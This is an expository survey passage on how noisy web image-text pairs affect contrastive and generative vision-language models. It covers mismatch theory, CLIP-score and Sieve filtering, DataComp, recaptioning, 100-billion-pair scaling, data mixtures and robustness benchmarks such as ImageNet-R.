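Web captions rarely leave a concept out entirely. Cai and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M for 146 concepts in 15 groups. On average, 2.16% of captions mentioned a given colour, but only 0.0118% mentioned a given kind of photo editing. Even the lower figure is about 49,000 captions. CLIP models trained on this dataset did well on often-mentioned groups such as animals and objects, and much worse on emotions and on traits judged from appearance, regardless of model size. This fits the theory, but emotions are also harder to see than animals. The test images also came from Flickr searches for each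 concept's name, so some labels may be wrong.

### How much data random mismatch costs

With limited data, mismatches also make learning slower. Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*, analysed this for linear encoders, which can only take weighted sums of their inputs. They assume that an image $x$ and a text $y$ both consist of a few shared properties plus independent noise. With a simplified contrastive loss, training then amounts to factorising one matrix,

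$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\,y_i^\top$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs. (The exact version first subtracts the averages.) Each entry of $S$ records how strongly one image measurement and one text measurement rise and fall together. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into its strongest patterns, recovers the shared properties.

Mismatched pairs add products that average to zero. This leaves the pattern in place but multiplies its strength by $1-\eta$, while the chance fluctuations in $S$ still shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The error is therefore proportional to

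$$\frac{1}{(1-\eta)\sqrt{n}}$$

Nakada and colleagues proved that the error is, up to a logarithmic factor, no larger than this as long as some fixed share of the pairs is correct. Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved that in the worst case it is no smaller. They also worked out how much filtering can reduce the error. A perfect filter would leave $(1-\eta)n$ clean pairs and an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{(1-\eta)n}$. If both formulas hold with the same constant, the number of raw pairs needed to match one clean pair is as follows.

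| Share of mismatched pairs | Without filtering | With a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |

This is the best mathematical support for the ALIGN paper's claim that scale can make up for noise. If 30% of ALIGN's 1.8 billion pairs were random mismatches, the full dataset would be as useful as about 880 million clean pairs. At 90%, it would be as useful as only 18 million, and a good filter would help far more than adding another billion pairs.

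Real filters are imperfect, so Pareek and colleagues analysed one that learns from the noisy data itself. A first model trains on half of the pairs and scores the other half, and a second model trains on the pairs that score above a threshold. With the best threshold, when many pairs are clean, the error is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{(1-\eta)n}$, the same rate as with a perfect filter. When few are clean, the error is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, a bound that does not depend on the share of clean pairs.

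That second result is surprising because it improves on discarding every mismatch. It does so because some mismatched texts happen to fit their images. If a caption written for one photograph of a dog on a lawn is paired with a different photograph of a dog on a lawn, the filter keeps the pair, and the model can learn from it.

The guarantee holds only if the first model is already fairly good. The number of pairs must also exceed a multiple of $1/(1-\eta)^2$, so reducing the clean share from 10% to 1% raises the minimum a hundredfold. In a simulation with 10 million pairs, the errors followed the formulas until the clean share became too small to meet this condition. The best threshold also depends on the clean share, which nobody knows for web data.

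In a small neural-network test by Nakada and colleagues, cleaning helped only when the noise was heavy. They paired 500 images of handwritten digits with 500 of clothes, matching each digit to one type of garment, then deleted true pairs and added false ones at the same rate. At a rate of 0.1, the model matched 68.4% of test images correctly without cleaning and 67.5% with it. At 0.3, it matched 15.9% without cleaning and 66.2% with it. The share of wrong training pairs was higher than these rates because there are nine times as many possible false pairs as true ones. At a rate of 0.3, about four in five training pairs were wrong.

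### Spurious details and rewritten captions

*Contrastive Learning with Data Misalignment* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to nonlinear encoders with one hidden layer and errors that follow a pattern. In its model, the text in a web pair sometimes omits a visible feature and sometimes includes an irrelevant feature that tends to appear with it. One example is a car advertisement whose caption gives the price.

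They prove that a model trained on mismatched pairs mixes linked features, so that each artificial neuron responds to both a true feature and the false one linked to it. The model therefore misclassifies a fixed share of test images, even with a very large number of web pairs.

In the mathematical model, rewriting the captions corrects the problem caused by mismatched pairs. A caption generator trained on a small clean dataset writes new captions for the web images, and a filter keeps either the new caption or the original, whichever scores higher. The probability of a spurious feature then falls from a constant to roughly one over the number of features, and test errors become rare.

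In simulations with 50 features, nearly all stayed separate when the chance of a spurious feature was 30%. At 35%, even the model trained on rewritten captions did much worse. The proof also assumes that captions in the clean set mention every feature of the image. Human-written captions also leave things out, so a generator trained on them would learn to do the same.

### How detailed captions can improve robustness

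Detail in captions may also help when test images differ from the training images. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of photographs of cows that nearly always stand on grass. Grass looks much the same everywhere while cows vary, so an ordinary classifier trained on labels relies on the grass.

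A contrastive model also has to tell one cow caption from another, which makes the differences between cows useful. In the linear model of Xue and colleagues, a photograph's score against the prompt for "cow" is about

$$(1+v)\,c+(2q-1)\,g$$

where $c$ and $g$ measure how cow-like and how grassy the photograph is, $v$ is the variance in the animals' appearance, and $q$ is the share of training photographs with the usual background. If $v=1$ and $q$ is close to 1, the cow counts twice as much as the grass.

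With these values, when the background no longer depends on the class, the contrastive model classifies at least 81% of test images correctly, and no model could exceed 85%. The classifier trained on labels gets at most 67% right. Among only the images with the "wrong" background, the contrastive model gets 69% right and the classifier at most 33%.

The advantage depends on captions that describe the cow. If they only name it, the variance drops out of the formula, the cow and the grass count equally, and accuracy on the wrong backgrounds falls to 50%. Describing the grass in detail makes almost no difference.

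Caption details about other objects can help too. If every picture labelled "tree" has green leaves, a model can still learn that some trees are bare if the caption of a wolf photograph mentions a leafless tree. Xue and colleagues derive a threshold for how often captions must mention such side details. For example, the threshold is 44% with 200 classes, a misleading feature twice as strong as the true one, and side details at half strength. The model is always right above the threshold and right at most half the time below it. The change is abrupt because this version of the analysis has no noise in the images or texts.

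Other researchers dispute that CLIP's robustness comes from the contrastive loss. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this robustness almost entirely to the choice of training data, after experiments that varied the loss and the use of language. Wang et al. (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue from their own theory that the loss cannot add robustness. Their project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, explains that CLIP learns to match the background whenever captions correlate with it strongly enough.

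The two theories are compatible if they apply to different kinds of captions. Xue and colleagues assume that captions describe the animal independently of its surroundings, whereas a web caption such as "cows grazing" fits grass about as well as it fits cows.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas for random mismatch assume that a stray text is unrelated to its image. The thumbnail labels from Wikipedia's software and Flamingo's mismatches within a web page both break this assumption. For an image typical of the sites that use the thumbnail label, the label's ratio $r$ is well above 1, and the learner treats it as a good description.

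Real encoders cannot produce every pattern of scores because of the limits of a single embedding. Uesaka and colleagues add that training may not find the best scores even if an encoder could represent them. The proof that noise preserves the order of the texts does not show which scores such an encoder will get wrong. Linear encoders are even less like the transformers in use. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* analyses transformer-based encoders, which are closer to those in use, and finds that rare features make it harder to separate true features from noise.

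In the model of Pareek and colleagues, every clean pair has the same expected score, which makes filtering easier than it is on web data. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, call separating hard but correct pairs from noisy ones an unsolved problem. In their method, a CLIP model repeatedly selects its training data as it learns. Likely clean pairs get double weight, but the rest stay in the training data, so the model can still learn later from a correct but unusual pair that scores badly early on.

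*Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* reports that removing difficult examples can improve downstream classification, even though it leaves less training data. But average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on rare kinds of examples falls.

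## Training experiments on data quantity and quality

In the simplest mathematical models, a learner can make up for random mismatches with extra data. Jia and colleagues measured how much extra data a real model needs. They trained a medium-sized version of ALIGN on random samples of its own pairs and, for comparison, on Conceptual Captions, a set of three million pairs that had been cleaned much more strictly. The last column again gives nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet.

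| Training pairs | COCO image to text, R@1 | COCO text to image, R@1 | ImageNet neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million, cleaned | 18.9 | 15.5 | 48.7 |
| 3 million, noisy | 8.1 | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| 6 million, noisy | 15.8 | 11.9 | 47.9 |
| 12 million, noisy | 23.8 | 17.5 | 51.4 |
| 180 million, noisy | 52.0 | 39.2 | 68.8 |
| 1.8 billion, noisy | 55.4 | 41.7 | 69.3 |

With three million pairs each, training on the cleaned data gave more than twice the R@1 of training on the noisy data. Increasing the noisy data fourfold, to twelve million pairs, gave better results than either and more than made up for its lower quality.

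A year later, Alayrac and colleagues at DeepMind got what looks like the opposite result. They trained a small image-text matching model on either ALIGN's 1.8 billion pairs or 312 million pairs with longer descriptions that they had collected. Training on the smaller dataset gave better results on every measure, with 40.8% against 35.2% on ImageNet and 38.6 against 32.2 for COCO image-to-text R@1. They concluded that the quality of training data can matter more than its quantity.

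### How often the model repeats its data

The two experiments differ greatly in how often the model went over the same pairs. DeepMind's run used a million batches of 2,048 pairs, or about two billion pairs counting repeats. This was enough for 6.6 passes over the pairs with longer text, but only 1.1 over ALIGN's. In a run this short, ALIGN's extra pairs could only replace a few repetitions, and a model still learns from repeated pairs.

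Jia and colleagues at Google repeated their small datasets far more. They trained on Conceptual Captions for a tenth of their usual million steps. If they kept the batch size of 16,384, the model saw every pair about 500 times. They report that it overfitted, memorising the training pairs at the expense of new ones. A smaller version of ALIGN, with less capacity to memorise, scored 22.1 in image-to-text search after training on the cleaned pairs, close to the larger version's 23.8 after training on twelve million noisy ones. They give no score for the smaller version trained on those noisy pairs, so the factor of four is a rough guide at best.

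Interpolation between the rows of the table suggests that the noisy data would match the cleaned data at seven to nine million pairs, two to three times the number of cleaned pairs. In the formula for linear encoders without filtering, that ratio corresponds to a mismatch share of 30 to 40%. Vague captions and overfitting also affect the ratio, so this range is not a measurement of the mismatch share.

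*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) gives a general account of the trade-off between quality and quantity. Good pairs are limited in number and quickly lose value when repeated, so unseen pairs of lower quality eventually become more useful. For example, if a clean pair is worth one unit on the first pass and half as much on each further pass, it is worth 0.5 on the second pass and 0.25 on the third. An unseen noisy pair worth 0.3 is therefore more useful from the third pass on. The paper fits curves of this kind to subsets of different quality and uses them to predict how a mixture will perform without training on it. Its main conclusion is that choosing a filter sensibly requires knowing how long training will last.

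If this explanation is right, the two results are compatible. Noisy pairs help a developer who has plenty of computing power but too little data. A developer with billions of pairs and a short run is limited by the number of training steps and should use them on good pairs.

"Quality" also means different things for these datasets. The cleaning of Conceptual Captions mainly removed or rewrote bad texts. Alayrac and colleagues chose websites with rich descriptions, so their pairs probably contain fewer mismatches and omit less of what the images show. Adding more ordinary alt-text does not supply the information that alt-text regularly omits. This may have contributed to ALIGN's worse result, though the experiment cannot separate it from the effect of repetition.

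Quantity also has diminishing returns. Increasing the training data from 180 million noisy pairs to 1.8 billion raised the medium-sized model's image-to-text score by only 3.4 points. The smaller model's score rose by just 0.7 points, from 36.7 to 37.4.

### Training on good and noisy pairs together

Alayrac and colleagues also tried three ways of training the small matching model on both datasets at once. They computed the same number of gradients in every run, where a gradient is the set of weight changes that would lower the loss on one batch.

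| Training data | ImageNet | COCO image to text, R@1 | COCO text to image, R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN's pairs only | 35.2 | 32.2 | 23.7 |
| Longer pairs only | 40.8 | 38.6 | 31.1 |
| Both, mixed within each batch | 38.6 | 36.9 | 15.2 |
| Both, in alternating batches | 41.2 | 40.1 | 29.2 |
| Both, one batch of each before every weight change | 45.6 | 42.3 | 31.5 |

Adding the gradients from one batch of each dataset before updating the weights worked best. Mixing pairs from different datasets within a batch gave worse results than training only on the pairs with longer texts, and text-to-image search was worse even than with ALIGN alone. A plausible reason is that the contrastive loss trains the model to tell an image's own text from the others in the batch. If half of those texts are terse alt-text and half are full descriptions, the model can reject many wrong ones by their style, without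 regard to what the image shows, whereas separate batches prevent this.

So adding noisy pairs to good ones can help, but the benefit depends on how the training program batches them. A developer who had tried only mixed batches would have concluded that ALIGN's pairs were harmful.

The text-generating Flamingo lost more performance when trained without the web pages than without the image-text pairs, mainly in captioning. Without the pages, the smallest version's COCO captioning score fell from 86.5 to 54.1, while its question-answering accuracy on VQAv2 fell only from 55.8% to 52.7%.

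Alayrac and colleagues also replaced their 2.1 billion pairs with the 400 million in LAION-400M, which had been filtered with CLIP. The overall score fell from 70.7 to 66.4, less than half the loss from using no pairs at all. When they used CLIP's image encoder in place of their own, the score was 64.9 with either set of pairs. Their own encoder may work better with the original pairs because it was trained on them, but this is a guess, since each setting was run only once.

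The text used to train the language model mattered nearly as much as the image-text pairs. Alayrac and colleagues swapped the frozen language model for one trained on C4, a smaller and less filtered collection of web text. This lowered the overall score to 62.8 and VQAv2 accuracy to 47.1%. Poor text-only training data can therefore make a vision-language model worse at answering questions about images.

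### Filtering by CLIP score

Researchers usually filter image-text pairs from the web with an existing matching model, most often OpenAI's CLIP. A pair's CLIP score is the similarity between its image and text embeddings. Researchers score every pair, keep either those above a cut-off, such as LAION's 0.28, or a fixed share with the highest scores, and train a new model on what remains.

The CLIP scores of good and bad pairs lie close together, which makes the cut-off hard to set. In *Trust the Model*, Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues (2025) had another model rate about 5,000 web pairs from 1 to 10. The pairs rated 1 to 3 had an average CLIP score of 0.27, and those rated 9 or 10 had an average of 0.32.

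In *Sieve*, Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues show that filtering by score can discard well-matched pairs and keep poorly matched ones. A picture of the Great Sphinx of Giza captioned with exactly that name scores 0.25, while a picture of a living room captioned "The Best Places to Stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand" scores 0.30. A cut-off of 0.28 would discard the Sphinx and keep the living room.

They attribute such errors to CLIP's own training on noisy web pairs. If travel sites often put such titles above photographs of rooms, CLIP has learned to match the two. The filter is therefore circular and lets recurring misdescriptions through, as Google's filter for PaLI does.

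The circularity also makes a filter's benefit harder to measure, because a new model trained on pairs selected by CLIP indirectly acquires some of what CLIP learned from its own 400 million pairs. Nicolicioiu and colleagues object that most comparisons don't count those pairs. They add that CLIP is worse at matching images and texts about recent things, such as Covid-19 or the game Wordle, so a filter based on it may reject good pairs because they are new.

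A small experiment by Toibazar and colleagues shows the same problem more clearly. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated 5,000 pairs, people reviewed the ratings, and a smaller model learned to imitate them and then selected 3,500 pairs out of 20,000. Toibazar and colleagues trained one captioning model on the selection and another on all 20,000, and used Gemini to judge which model's captions were closer to the reference captions. Gemini chose the model trained on the selection for 297 of 500 images, or 59.4%. That is more than chance would explain, but the selection was itself based on Gemini's ratings.

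### DataComp and rival filters

DataComp, a public benchmark from 2023, was meant to make filters comparable. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), which tests AI agents on DataComp's smallest version, explains that the benchmark fixes the pool of pairs, the amount of training, the model's architecture and the tests, so participants choose only which pairs to keep. The pools range from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs, and the score is an average over 38 classification and search tasks.

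In DataComp's own trials, selecting pairs by CLIP score was among the best methods. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes another method, which sorts the pool's images into 100,000 groups by their embeddings and keeps the pairs in the groups closest to ImageNet's training images. Mahmoud and colleagues object that this amounts to preparing for the test, since ImageNet and its variants are among DataComp's 38 tasks. The objection seems right to me about benchmark scores, but it may not matter to a developer who wants a model for ImageNet-like photographs.

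Data Filtering Networks, another method from 2023, replaces OpenAI's CLIP with a matching model trained specifically for filtering. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, that model was trained on 357 million human-verified pairs, a private collection larger than DataComp's second-smallest pool. Its developers found that a model's scores on object-recognition tests barely predict how well it filters.

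*Sieve* takes a different route and compares text with text. A captioning model trained on 14 million fairly clean pairs writes several captions for each image. A program deletes phrases such as "a photo of" and uses a small language model to measure how similar each caption is to the alt-text. The highest similarity becomes the pair's score:

$$\text{score}(I,T)=\max_j\ \text{similarity}(G_j(I),\,T)$$

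Here $T$ is the alt-text of image $I$, and $G_j(I)$ is the $j$-th caption generated for it. For the Sphinx image, the captioning model generated "the great sphinx and the pyramids of giza", and the pair scored 0.91. For the living room image, it generated "a living room with a large window and a couch", and the pair scored 0.12.

On DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, *Sieve* alone beat the CLIP score by 1.8 points on average. Mahmoud and colleagues got the best average by weighting the Sieve and CLIP scores equally and keeping the top fifth of pairs, which added 2.6 points on that pool and 1.7 on the pool of 1.28 billion. Search tasks gained 2.7 points on the smaller pool and 4.5 on the larger. Some of the search gain may reflect caption style, because the captioning model had trained on COCO's captions and COCO search is one of the tests.

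All these filters evaluate one image-text pair at a time. *Concept Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining* (2026) argues that they ignore the balance of concepts across the dataset. For example, a thousand excellent pairs showing the same kind of sofa would all pass.

### When a filtered set runs out

Nicolicioiu and colleagues' experiments on DataComp's smallest pool show the effect of repetition. The pool has 12.8 million pairs, of which 11.5 million were still online. The table gives average scores over the 38 tasks for a short run and for one eight times as long.

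| Training data | 12.8 million pairs processed | 102 million pairs processed |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 13.5 | 19.0 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 15.8 | 17.3 |
| All pairs, with the top 30% by CLIP score added again | not reported | 19.6 |
| Self-filtering, top 30% | not reported | 19.2 |
| Self-filtering, top 40% | not reported | 19.5 |

In the shorter training run, the model went through the filtered pairs about four times and gained 2.3 points from filtering. In the longer run, it went through them about thirty times and lost 1.7 points. The effect of the same filter on the same pool therefore depended on the length of training, as *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* would predict.

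Self-filtering, in which the model being trained periodically selects pairs for extra weight, does not depend on CLIP. It improves on using all pairs by at most half a point, which is less than the variation of about one point between repeated runs. ImageNet scores varied much less between runs, and the gain there is clearer, from 9.0% to 9.6% when the top 30% of pairs got extra weight. A new model trained only on the final selection reached 9.9%, about the same as with CLIP's selection. So a model can select useful pairs from noisy data without outside help, at least on pools this small.

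Training for longer can also improve results more than filtering does. In another test, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained four models in turn, each on pairs selected by the one before, and the average rose from 13.5 to 15.6. A single model trained for the same number of steps on the unfiltered pool reached 18.4.

### Recaptioning

A developer can also keep an image and replace its text. In recaptioning, a captioning model describes each web image, and the next model trains on that description instead of the alt-text or alongside it. This removes file names and stray text without losing the images, and it can add details that alt-text usually omits. Recaptioned texts tend to be much longer, averaging 55 words in the dataset that Toibazar and colleagues used.

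Regenerated captions seem to benefit image encoders only modestly. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compared sources of captions for training an encoder and found a slightly higher average score with regenerated captions. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which matching models trained on machine-written captions gained less as the data grew, because the captions were less varied than alt-text, with fewer different nouns and three-word sequences.

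Machine-written captions tend to lose names. The description of the living room is more accurate than the original text, but it doesn't connect the picture with Kaikoura. The captioning model did name the Sphinx, which is among the most photographed objects in the world, but it could hardly have named St Oswald's Way from a picture of a few shops. Alt-text is often the only source for such names, and a model trained only on machine-written captions has no way to learn them.

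Recaptioning also replaces the varied mistakes of millions of web authors, many of which cancel out, with the systematic mistakes of a single captioning model. If that model habitually labels women in white coats as nurses, the new dataset will contain that error more consistently than the web did.

### From 10 billion to 100 billion pairs

Wang and colleagues carried out the largest test of data quantity. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, ten times as many as in the original WebLI, and called the dataset WebLI-100B. The text came from each image's alt-text and the title of the page. They removed harmful images, personal information and near-copies of test images, but did not filter pairs by how well the text matched the image.

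They trained SigLIP models of three sizes on the full dataset and on random subsets of one billion and 10 billion pairs. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, which meant 100 passes through the smaller subset, ten through the larger one or one through the full dataset. For each model size, this kept the amount of computation equal and changed only the number of distinct pairs. The results below are percentages for the middle model size.

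| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 68.8 | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| COCO image to text, R@1 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 54.7 |
| COCO text to image, R@1 | 31.8 | 35.7 | 37.5 |
| Country of a household photograph (Dollar Street) | 36.4 | 35.9 | 41.7 |
| Country of a photographed object (GeoDE) | 38.1 | 37.7 | 42.2 |
| Name of a household object (Dollar Street) | 49.8 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
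| Name of an object (GeoDE) | 94.0 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| Name of a landmark (Google Landmarks) | 49.6 | 53.6 | 54.3 |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion pairs improved results little on the established benchmarks, which consist largely of Western images. This model size gained one or two points on ImageNet and COCO, but the smallest model lost nearly two on COCO image-to-text search. A statistical test across all model sizes and established benchmarks gave a p-value of 0.9, meaning that differences like these would be common if the extra pairs had no effect.

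Dollar Street contains 38,000 photographs of household items from 63 countries. Wang and colleagues tested geo-localisation by fitting a classifier to the image embeddings, with ten labelled examples per class, to predict where each photograph came from. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the middle model size and from 40.9% to 46.3% for the largest. The p-value for all the cultural diversity tests together was 0.002.

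The gains in these tests, however, are large for telling where a photograph was taken and small for naming what it shows. With the largest model, the step to 100 billion pairs improved the naming of household objects by 1.2 points and of landmarks by 1.3. The middle-sized model did slightly better on Dollar Street geo-localisation with one billion pairs than with 10 billion. But all three model sizes improved on that test with the full dataset, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

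Would longer training on 10 billion pairs have closed the gap? To estimate this, Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's error at several points in training:

$$f(x)=\alpha x^{-c}+\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the number of examples processed, $\alpha$ and $c$ describe how fast the error falls, and $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains however long training continues. For Dollar Street geo-localisation at the middle size, the curves level off at an accuracy of 39.9% with 10 billion pairs and 42.5% with 100 billion. If the extrapolation is right, repeating old pairs cannot fully replace adding new ones here.

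The likely reason is that scenes from countries with few web pages make up a tiny share of any sample, and a tenfold increase in data gives the model ten times as many different examples of them. The same holds for languages. Telugu, which accounts for less than 0.04% of the web, benefited a lot, and on a search test in 36 languages, rarer languages gained more than common ones.

More training data did not reduce systematic gender bias. Wang and colleagues had the models match random ImageNet pictures with either "Male" or "Female", and the models chose "Male" about 85% of the time at every dataset size. Associations between gender and occupations such as "nurse" or "doctor" did not weaken with more data either. One would expect this if the extra pairs repeat the same pattern.

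### What quality filters cost

Wang and colleagues then compared three sets of five billion English pairs. They selected one with CLIP, another with a filter trained on their own web data, and the third at random. The CLIP-filtered set gave the best results on the Western benchmarks, but both filtered sets gave worse results than the random one on tests of cultural diversity.

All three sets were in English and the same size, so neither language nor quantity can explain the loss. The loss is consistent with the audits of CommonPool, in which CLIP's filter favoured Western websites and stock photographs. A developer who tested only on ImageNet and COCO would adopt the CLIP filter without noticing the loss.

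Changing the data mixture can help without discarding any pairs. Seven rare languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, together made up 0.5% of the raw data. Wang and colleagues raised each to 1% by repeating its pairs. Search improved in those languages and got slightly worse in the common ones. Jia and colleagues had earlier found a similar loss when they trained a multilingual ALIGN on 1.8 billion pairs in more than 100 languages, the same number of pairs as the English model. Its average recall on an English search test was 90.2%, compared with 92.2% for the English model. It also reached 84.1% in German and 84.9% in French.

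### Does a text-generating model need more pairs?

The benefits of 100 billion pairs did not clearly carry over to text generation. Wang and colleagues put their middle-sized image encoders into PaliGemma, a compact text-generating model, and trained it further on captioning, question answering and other tasks. With the encoder frozen, average scores were 73.6 for the encoder trained on one billion pairs, 72.7 for 10 billion and 73.9 for 100 billion. When the encoder was also trained on these tasks, the scores were 75.1, 73.7 and 75.3. The tasks did not include geo-localisation, where the encoders had differed most.

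The image encoder in a vision-language model may not need web text. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained encoders on the same two billion web images with and without their texts. The image-only encoders improved more with size, up to seven billion weights, and matched CLIP-style encoders on a wide range of question-answering tests. They cannot link images to text by themselves, so a language model has to learn that link in later training. Even so, some of the benefit that developers attribute to web captions may come from the variety of web images.

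### Curation and mixtures for text-generating models

Current text-generating models learn from much more than alt-text, and the largest recent gains come from changing that mixture of data. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, trained models with the same architecture and the same budget of 25 billion tokens on two versions of a dataset. The baseline was about 10 million examples from MAmmoTH-VL, a public collection of questions, answers and captions about single images. For the other version, the team removed duplicates, filtered the examples, changed the balance of topics and added synthetic data.

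With a language model of about two billion weights, curation raised the average score over 20 public benchmarks by 11.7 points. Models half and twice that size also improved. More than half of the 11.7-point gain came from four benchmarks that test whether the model can locate something in an image, where scores rose by about 34 points on average. The average gain on the other 16 was about six points.

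The team had used the formats of 11 of the benchmarks, including those four, to design the mixture and some of the synthetic data. On the nine benchmarks that did not influence the design, the average score rose 7.2 points to 59.4, and every score improved. This gain is the fairer estimate of how much curation helps on unfamiliar tests. Results also varied less between repeated runs, with the standard deviation for each ability falling from 2.47 to 0.82 points.

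The comparison provides little evidence about noisy alt-text, because the baseline was already a collection of prepared questions and answers. It also changes four things at once, so it cannot show that filtering caused the total effect.

Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such effects in *DataComp-VLM*. They gathered 160 datasets of four kinds: image-caption pairs, interleaved web pages, plain text, and instruction data, meaning examples of requests with suitable answers. They trained models with one to eight billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. The choice of mixture mattered more than filtering. Mixtures heavy in instruction data did better than those heavy in captions, and the gap grew with scale. An eight-billion-weight model trained on the best mixture scored 63.6% on 33 tests, 5.4 points higher than with the previous best open dataset.

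This does not necessarily contradict DatologyAI's result, since its team also changed the data mixture and added examples made for particular tasks. It also does not overturn the filtering experiments on matching models. Those models train only on image-text pairs, whereas a text-generating model can get explicit answers about counts, positions and printed words from other data. Instruction data can supply information that captions regularly leave out, which even a perfect filter cannot add.

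It is less clear how much compute a developer needs to find a good mixture. *DecoupleMix* reports that the best proportions from small trial runs carry over to larger models without adjustment. Farina and colleagues found that the performance gap between mixtures grows with scale, so a developer could find the right mixture in a small trial and still underestimate its benefit.

The best ratio of plain text to image-text data also depends on what the model is for. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* tested different ratios on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A ratio of 70 to 30 gave better visual understanding, while 90 to 10 preserved more of the language model's original ability.

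## Training experiments on robustness

ImageNet and COCO consist mostly of ordinary photographs. To test models on other kinds of images, researchers have built variants of ImageNet that keep its classes but change the images. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, misclassified. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from odd angles and against odd backgrounds.

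Classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels do badly on most of these. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) gives the scores of a ResNet-101, a useful baseline for the zero-shot scores of CLIP, ALIGN and PaLI.

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP | ALIGN | PaLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.2 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 72.1 |
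| ImageNet-V2 | 65.6 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 64.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 39.8 | 88.9 | 92.2 | 82.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 4.5 | 77.2 | 75.8 | 44.7 |

The ResNet-101 and ALIGN score within a point of each other on ImageNet, but they are 52 points apart on ImageNet-R and 71 points apart on ImageNet-A. Part of the ImageNet-A gap arises because the test consists of pictures that a close relative of the ResNet-101 misclassified. The ImageNet-R gap can't be explained this way.

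PaLI's and ALIGN's robustness scores are not directly comparable, although PaLI looks less robust. ALIGN's scores average over many prompts, while Chen and colleagues used the single phrase "Photo of" for PaLI, even when the picture was a drawing. PaLI's input images were also smaller, at 224 pixels a side against the 289 used to train ALIGN, and its image encoder was trained on labelled pictures instead of alt-text. As on ImageNet, that encoder scored much higher outside PaLI, reaching 84.9% on ObjectNet against PaLI's 42.6%.

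### Effective robustness

A better classifier tends to do better on every test, so a high score on sketches may only mean that the model is good in general. Researchers therefore fit a curve $\beta$ through the scores of many models trained on ImageNet. The curve gives the accuracy on a shifted test that one would expect from a model's accuracy on ImageNet. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model $f$ exceeds it:

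$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Ordinary models that get 68% on ImageNet get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so a model that gets 68% on ImageNet and 45% on ImageNet-Sketch would have an effective robustness of about 31 points.

Earlier work found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same curve. Dataset size alone therefore can't explain why CLIP and ALIGN are far above that curve.

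### Captions, loss or pictures

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways, and Alex Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They needed images with both class labels and natural text, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs that came from Flickr. They then trained one network on the images and labels, and another on the images and text with CLIP's contrastive loss.

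Both networks fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained CLIP text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. So training on language instead of labels, using the same images, made no visible difference to robustness.

One experiment in this series tested the effect of noisy text. The network got 31.5% on ImageNet when trained on the original, rambling Flickr texts, and 50.5% when every text was replaced by a template such as "A photo of a payphone". The models trained with templates followed the same robustness trend, so the noise lowered accuracy by 19 points but did not change effective robustness. This evidence is limited because the models were weak by current standards and about 94% of the Flickr texts contained the name of the right class, which is surely a higher rate than for raw alt-text.

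The second experiment removed most of the language from training but kept the robustness. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photographs with English text, are more robust than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues started from a network trained on those photographs without their text, which had learned to recognise two altered versions of the same picture. They then trained it as a classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for CLIP, and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, against 19.9%. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. The training used no language model, although the captions still supplied the labels through simple word matching.

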